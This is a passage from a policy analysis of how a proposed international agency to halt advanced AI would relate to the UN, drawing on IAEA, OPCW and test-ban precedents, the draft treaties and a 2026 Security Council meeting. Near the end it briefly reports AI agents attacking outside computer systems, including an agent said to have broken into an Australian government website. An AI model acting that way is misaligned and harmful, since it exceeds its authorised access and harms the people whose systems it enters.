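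Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002, so Israel did not need the Agency to find it. Inspectors' knowledge of underground halls and the location of uranium would have been more useful for planning an attack. No public evidence shows that anyone at the Agency passed this information on, although such evidence would rarely become public.

Grossi's public remarks caused a further dispute in March 2026, during the second war. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* reports that he said Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna called such remarks a breach of the safeguards agreement and the Statute. According to *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, he had even referred to coordinates. The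 remark reported by Iran International is much vaguer. Still, Iran itself had told the Agency about the plant, and a Director General should be careful about discussing a site's location while other countries are bombing the area.

Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reports that Iran repeated the accusation on 5 November 2026, when its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Grossi was passing information to the country's enemies. Even without proof, the accusation gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out.

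A halt agency would find it harder to dismiss such a charge. Both draft treaties require each country to register the location, number and type of its AI chips within 120 days, and both let members attack facilities as a last resort. Under the MIRI draft, the register would go directly to the United States and China, so a third country would be giving two likely attackers a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable.

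### Evidence that can be copied

A halt agency would also hold evidence that is dangerous in itself. Anyone who has a model's weights, the parameters set in training, can run the model without training it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaties leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run it. A government that obtained the weights of a forbidden model this large could therefore use it unnoticed.

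Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A stolen training method is closer to being usable, because many countries already have chips. The method could also help developers stay below the threshold.

If the agency had a duty like Article IX, the Council could ask for the weights and the training code. Fifteen governments would then have copies, and five of the ten elected members change each year. The compromise of 2002 would not work well either. The permanent members could already build nuclear weapons, so they learned relatively little from the full declaration. Russia has a permanent seat but is well behind the United States and China in AI, so it could learn a great deal from a forbidden American or Chinese model.

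### Two rules for declared training runs

The two drafts differ most over who may see information about the runs that developers declare.

| | The book's draft | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Routine information | Stays with the agency | Goes to the United States and China |
| After a violation | All parties get enough information to judge for themselves | The two powers have everything already; they may brief other states they select |
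| Copies of the model | The agency may request them | The technical body may request them, but inspectors may not take data off the site |

The book's rule protects developers who obey the limits, because the agency tells their competitors and rival governments nothing about their work. But the protection ends when the agency finds a violation, which is when the information is likely to be most dangerous. All parties must then receive "sufficient information to determine whether a violation occurred". The draft does not define "sufficient", so governments could argue over it as they could over "required" in Article IX. The agency should interpret the word narrowly, because a log of chip use may prove a violation just as well as the training code does.

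The MIRI rule protects trust between the two leading powers. The technical body must give both of them everything it receives or generates and may not "filter or withhold" anything, so neither has to rely on the agency's word. Other countries get less protection for their secrets and no right to check the evidence themselves.

Read literally, this rule conflicts with other parts of the draft. The technical body can obtain copies of trained models, but under another article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run in China, the technical body would have to pass the report to Beijing, and the details might identify the engineer.

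Intelligence services would have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues suggest adopting the third-party rule these services use, under which anyone who receives a secret needs the source's permission to share it. This rule is hard to reconcile with a duty to give both powers everything. The United States would hesitate to submit evidence of a hidden Chinese data center if China would immediately learn how American intelligence had found it. The duty should therefore exclude model weights, whistleblowers' identities and intelligence from other governments.

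Both drafts let the agency's head share detailed information with governments or the public if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The exception could be vital in an emergency, but it lets one person release information that nobody can take back. A second official should have to agree, at least before the agency releases weights or code.

### Reporting a verdict without the data

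When reporting a breach of a training threshold, the agency could give its verdict without the dangerous data. The Council needs to know who trained the model, where, on how many chips and for how long, along with the FLOP estimate and the accused state's reply. None of this would help anyone copy the model, though the location could help an attacker. Article II already permits such a report.

Governments would still have to believe the verdict, and the complaints of 2002 suggest that some would suspect the agency of hiding weak evidence. The agency could let experts from Council members examine the files in a secure room, without phones or storage devices, much as nuclear inspectors read sensitive designs on a state's premises. It could also publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they are altered. Later reviewers could then confirm that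 they were seeing the original evidence.

A secure room protects model weights much better than it protects training methods, because experts can remember what they read. Nobody can memorize 671 billion weights, but a researcher might need only a few minutes to understand a new training technique. The agency should show code that contains such a technique only to a few experts whom both the accused state and the Council accept.

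Banned research is the hardest case, because the method itself may be the only evidence. If the agency published its full reasons for calling a technique forbidden, it might teach readers the technique. It could instead publish the category of research and the rule that the state broke, and keep the technical explanation in a sealed annex, though researchers and accused states would then learn less from its past decisions.

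The agency's agreement with the United Nations could entitle the Security Council to the agency's verdict and measurements in every case, but allow it only supervised access to weights and code. The Council might still use Chapter VII to order a government to hand over the files, but a veto of that order by the United States or China might keep a dangerous model from spreading.

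## Other designs: chemical weapons, nuclear tests and the draft AI treaties

Since 1957 the United Nations has made comparable agreements with two other bodies that verify arms control treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do not make or keep chemical weapons. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Both signed their agreements in 2000, and in most respects their obligations to the United Nations are lighter than the IAEA's.

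### The agreements of 2000

The UN's relationship agreements with the nuclear test ban and chemical weapons bodies are in the General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission* (2000) and *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). The table compares them with the IAEA's agreement.

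| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Autonomous, "under the aegis" of the UN | "Independent, autonomous", in a working relationship with the UN | An "entity in working relationship" with the UN |
| Regular reports | To the General Assembly at each regular session | To the Assembly and the Security Council, as its Executive Council mandates | It "may submit" reports |
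| Reports of breaches | Every case of non-compliance, to the Assembly and the Security Council | Cases of "particular gravity", to both | No clause |
| Information and help on request | To the Security Council | To the Assembly or the Security Council | To the UN |
| UN resolutions | The Agency must consider them | The Director-General brings them to the attention of the OPCW's organs | The Executive Secretary brings them to the commission's attention |
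| Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice | The Assembly gave a general authorization | The Assembly decides on each request | No right to request them |

Neither text keeps the word "aegis" or the unequal rule on agendas. In the OPCW's agreement, the head of each organization brings the other's proposals to the attention of the relevant organ. The OPCW did worse than the IAEA on advisory opinions, because it has to ask the General Assembly each time it wants one, as the American delegate Wadsworth had suggested for the IAEA.

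The OPCW also promises the General Assembly the same information and assistance as the Security Council. Its right to withhold confidential material is subject to that promise, although the promise applies only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which has its own secrecy rules. A halt agency should not copy this clause, because if the Assembly could request evidence about a forbidden model, the agency might have to argue over secrecy with a body of 193 governments.

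The OPCW's timetable is a more useful precedent. The OPCW began work in 1997 without a UN relationship agreement and signed one in October 2000. The agreement applied provisionally from the day it was signed, almost eleven months before the General Assembly approved it. A halt agency could likewise start inspecting under its own treaty and settle its UN relationship later.

The test-ban commission has lighter duties partly because it is only preparing for a future organization. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*, the United Nations had never before made a relationship agreement with a preparatory commission. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

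The commission has nonetheless been monitoring for decades, and its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. CTBTO describes the commission as an independent organization with its own membership and budget. It sends its data to member states, which decide for themselves what happened, but it cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

A halt agency could also begin by registering chips and testing its monitoring equipment while governments ratify the treaty. But the treaty's drafters should avoid the list of 44. If every country with an advanced chip industry had to ratify before the treaty took effect, a single government could keep inspectors out of all the others' data centers for decades.

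### Cases of "particular gravity"

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW more choice than the IAEA has about what to report. Its 41-member Executive Council first consults the suspected state and can set a deadline for it to fix the problem. Under Article VIII, the Council must take a case of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

A second route runs through the Conference of all the parties. Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a state's rights and recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and must bring cases of particular gravity to the same two UN organs. Scher and colleagues cite this article as a precedent but attribute the referral to the Executive Council. The OPCW's agreement with the United Nations correctly assigns it to the Conference. Because the Conference normally meets only once a year, a halt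 agency that copied Article XII alone would lack the first route, which is faster.

The OPCW has to report only grave breaches to the UN and can deal with a minor one alone. Governments therefore have less reason to block a finding of a breach there than at the IAEA, which must report any breach it finds.

But the Convention does not define "particular gravity", so governments can argue about that instead. The Executive Council also needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance, whereas the IAEA's Board needs only a simple majority of those voting.

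A halt agency could use numerical thresholds to define the gravity of a violation. It would automatically refer any training run above 10^24 FLOP to the Security Council, along with any undeclared cluster above a fixed size. If a laboratory declared a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP a week late, the agency could handle the matter itself. It would still have to judge the gravity of forbidden research, which can't be measured in FLOP.

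### Syria

Syria was not a party to the Convention when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. A UN team that included OPCW inspectors was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. Under its relationship agreement, the OPCW cooperates with the Secretary-General when chemical weapons may have been used in a country outside the Convention, and makes its resources available to him when he asks.

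After the attack, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria applied to join the Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable on 27 September, and the Security Council unanimously made it binding the same day in resolution 2118, 37 days after the attack. The Convention did not take effect for Syria until 14 October. By June 2014, about 1,300 metric tons of declared chemicals had left the country.

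The rule on grave cases did little to bring this about, because the Security Council already knew of the attack and the two powers had made their deal before the OPCW's Executive Council voted. Once the powers had agreed, the OPCW's ties with the United Nations made it possible to have the inspectors, the timetable and the binding order in place within two weeks.

The arrangement worked much less well when Russia and the United States disagreed. Chlorine attacks began in 2014, and in 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. Under Resolution 2118, the Council was to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria violated the resolution, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That autumn, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend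 the team's mandate.

The OPCW then took over the task. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. In their first report, in April 2020, the staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office.

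The OPCW's members thus reached the two-thirds majority against Syria that the IAEA's members never reached against South Africa or Israel, even though a permanent member of the Security Council was protecting Syria. But losing its vote did not make Syria cooperate. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in.

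Syria is a single case, but it shows how the same Convention worked in the same country as relations between the great powers changed. The Security Council acted within weeks when Russia and the United States agreed, but could not even keep its investigators at work when they disagreed. A halt agency's treaty should therefore let its members vote to extend the inspectors' mandate, as the OPCW's members did in 2018. The agency could then continue an investigation after a veto, although it would still depend on others to stop a violator.

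### Who would govern a halt agency

The draft AI treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties and an Executive Council. The MIRI draft has only a council and a technical body.

| | IAEA | The book's draft | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 35 members, with seats for the most advanced in atomic technology | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, which may add others |
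| Approval of a challenge inspection | No direct equivalent | Majority of the council | Consensus |
| Can one member block a finding? | No | No | Yes |
| Who pays | All members | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | The council's members |

The book's draft copies the structure of the Security Council without the veto. Each of the fifteen members has one vote, and eight votes are a majority. The five permanent members would need three more votes to approve a challenge inspection, and the ten elected members could outvote all five.

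Copying the Security Council's membership is a questionable choice for AI. Britain, France and Russia would have guaranteed seats, while the Netherlands, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, would have to win election to two-year terms. A halt agency could follow the IAEA's Board instead and reserve seats for the countries with the most AI chips or the most important chipmaking industries, since it could not inspect effectively without them.

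The United States and China would probably object more strongly to being outvoted. Under the book's draft, eight members could send inspectors into an American data center against American wishes and, if they found a violation, require the United States to give up hardware. Both countries accept that they have no veto on the IAEA's Board, but IAEA safeguards hardly limit them, while a halt would limit them more than anyone else.

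The MIRI draft avoids this objection by requiring consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the council, which gives both countries a veto over almost everything. China could block a challenge inspection in China, and the United States could block a finding that an American company had broken the limit. This veto goes further than the one in the Security Council, which a permanent member cannot use to stop the IAEA's Board from finding its ally in non-compliance.

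Scher and colleagues rely on other protections against cheating. The United States and China would each run their own verification, using their intelligence services and all the technical body's data. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still reach its own conclusion and respond. This may be enough for two powers that can watch and threaten each other. A country such as Brazil or Indonesia would have to trust the two powers' account, because it would have no seat on the council and no right to the data.

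The voting rules also affect how long an emergency change to a training threshold lasts. In both drafts, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The book's draft gives the council 24 hours to seek consensus, then requires a majority of members present and voting. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough. Under the MIRI draft, either power could make the change lapse by vetoing its approval. If the Director-General cut the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP after a breakthrough in training methods, one veto would restore the old limit after 30 days.

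Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond more quickly. It needs fewer negotiations, and two governments that agree can act at once. The advantage disappears when they disagree, which is most likely when one of them is accused of a violation.

### What the drafts say about the United Nations

Neither draft's articles on disputes and enforcement require the agency to report a violation to the United Nations. The MIRI draft comes closest in its commentary on Article XI, where Scher and colleagues describe how the OPCW brings cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, then write that their own council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". That wording leaves the choice to the United States and China, so either could refuse to escalate a case in which it was the violator.

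Article XII, which allows attacks as a last resort, is almost identical in the two drafts and covers both members and non-members. Outside emergencies, a state must first try other approaches "such as, but not limited to" trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Because these are only examples, a government could try sanctions and visa bans, then attack without going to the Council.

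Both drafts base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", on the grounds that the scale and speed of the danger may require a state to act first. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and its developer may have no intention of harming anyone. Israel also claimed self-defense for its raid on Osirak, and the Security Council condemned the raid.

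The drafters' best reply is that superintelligence could kill everyone, so waiting for an attack would make self-defense pointless. This is a serious argument for changing the law, or for having the Security Council give its approval in advance. It is weaker as a reading of Article 51, because governments could use the same reasoning to attack any technology they considered dangerous enough.

Members of the treaty would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the promise would not bind the Security Council or states outside the treaty. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report measures of self-defense to the Security Council immediately. The drafts provide only for a public statement, which a state can delay for security reasons, and a later review by the agency's own council. A state that relied on Article 51 would have to report to the Security Council anyway,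 so the treaty should include that requirement.

The book's withdrawal rule also leaves out the United Nations. A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council. The book's draft borrows the NPT's language about "extraordinary events" but requires the state to notify only the agency, twelve months ahead. During that year, the state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Requiring notice to the Security Council as well would be an easy change, and it would give the Council a year to decide whether the withdrawal threatened peace.

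### Earlier proposals

Older plans for limiting AI left the relationship with the United Nations even more open. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. It left the enforcement agency, and so the agency's relationship with the United Nations, to later negotiations. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, added an international safety commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal.

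A tribunal would depart substantially from the 1957 model. It could rule on whether a disputed training run broke the limit, whereas the IAEA leaves findings of non-compliance to a board of governments. Judges might be less open to political pressure, but they would need more time than inspectors have during a fast run. They would be more useful for reviewing a finding afterward, or for deciding when a violator had returned to compliance.

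The United Nations' 39-member advisory body on AI published seven recommendations in September 2024 (CNews, *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США*, 2026). Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The report did not recommend an inspection agency, but it said that governments might need a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

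The advisory body did not set a measurable threshold for that, and its report predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. Governments that want a halt agency can therefore cite the report's condition, but opponents can reply that nobody has shown it has been met.

### Arguments over a tie

The first argument for a tie to the UN is legitimacy. The draft treaties would allow members to bomb facilities in countries that never accepted the limits. Those countries would have more reason to respect a finding if the agency had to present it to the General Assembly, where they could question it and reply. The advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of the seven major AI initiatives it examined, and a council of two powers would leave them out again.

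The United Nations also has legitimacy problems. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. India has no permanent seat, and neither does any country in Africa or Latin America. Having the agency report to the General Assembly would partly answer this criticism, but reserving five seats on the agency's own council for the permanent members, as the book's draft does, would make the problem worse.

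A tie to the UN also helps the agency reach states outside its treaty, unless a permanent member of the Security Council objects. Resolution 2118 bound Syria to the OPCW's timetable more than two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria. A vote of the OPCW's members could not have bound Syria before then.

The most common objection to tying a halt agency to the United Nations is speed. The Stimson Center says that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Even in the 37 days between the Ghouta attack and resolution 2118, 10,000 H100s could perform about 13 times the computation the proposed limit allows. But a tie causes such a delay only if the agency has to wait for the United Nations before it acts. Under its agreement, the OPCW informs the General Assembly and the Security Council of decisions its Conference has already taken. A halt agency could likewise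 stop a run first and report the halt the same day.

The hardest objection is that the great powers might refuse. The United States and China might accept limits from each other that they would not accept from an organization where Russia, France or a majority of small states had influence. The 2013 agreement on Syria's chemical weapons suggests a way around this. Russia and the United States settled the terms between themselves that September, and the OPCW and the Security Council adopted them 13 days later. The United States and China could similarly agree on a halt first and then bring it to the United Nations.

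The precedent is limited because Syria was a weak third country under threat of attack, whereas the United States and China would be binding themselves. It still shows that a deal between two powers can be tied to the UN, and the MIRI draft could add a duty to report without changing its council.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Governments stated their positions at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, which France convened on 23 September 2026 as that month's Council president. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and in 2025, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, although Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council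 meeting*, called the 2026 meeting only the second time that AI had formally been on the Council's agenda.

The heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the members. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models, a system for notifying countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments.

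Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and for rapid reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and international agreements on making AI safe by design.

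Amodei's proposal for verification comes closest to the work of a halt agency. Inspectors who could measure a model's abilities for one treaty could do much the same for another. But these proposals would let companies keep developing more capable AI, which a halt would forbid.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Altman said companies had slowed development on their own before and would do so again. Bengio told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Company promises are weaker than a treaty because each company decides how much slowing is necessary and competitors cannot check whether it has slowed down.

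The American government rejected both a pause and a global agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to stop development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that discussion at the United Nations must not "drift towards global governance". He had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council's 2025 debate, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported.

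China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite view of international institutions. CNews quotes him as calling for a consensus-based global system of governance as soon as possible. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a technological monopoly and urged countries to promote open-source AI.

Fu's support for global rules does not mean that China supports a halt. Open-source development means publishing models that anyone can copy and modify, and a halt agency would have to restrict some of that. China's emphasis on consensus could also let any government block a decision, which would suit an agency even less than the Security Council's five vetoes.

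The other permanent members were also divided. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reported that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write common rules within the United Nations. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should proceed by consensus. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and that Britain would make AI central to its presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

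The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. American opposition alone would have prevented a binding resolution. These public statements suggest that a halt agency with a UN mandate would first need a change in US policy, though they are not final negotiating positions.

### Talks between the United States and China

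The United States was more willing to talk to China directly. Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, Arab News reported. At the meeting, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. In its statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

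The dialogue's American name is misleading. According to RMF24, Trump announced "superintelligence" as the official American term for AI on 22 September, so the dialogue may concern AI in general. A halt treaty would need its own definition of superintelligence, or the United States could read a ban on it as a ban on all AI and reject the treaty for that reason.

The talks fit the MIRI draft's two-power council better than the book's council of fifteen. An incident channel does much less than either council would, because it carries technical warnings about dangers but doesn't limit what governments may build. It could still give officials practice in exchanging them, and a halt agency might later use the same procedures.

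A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries that AI incidents affect. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An arrangement that covered only Washington and Beijing would not require either to warn Australia about such an incident. The IAEA's relationship agreement is a wider model because the agency's reports of non-compliance go to the General Assembly, where Australia has a seat.
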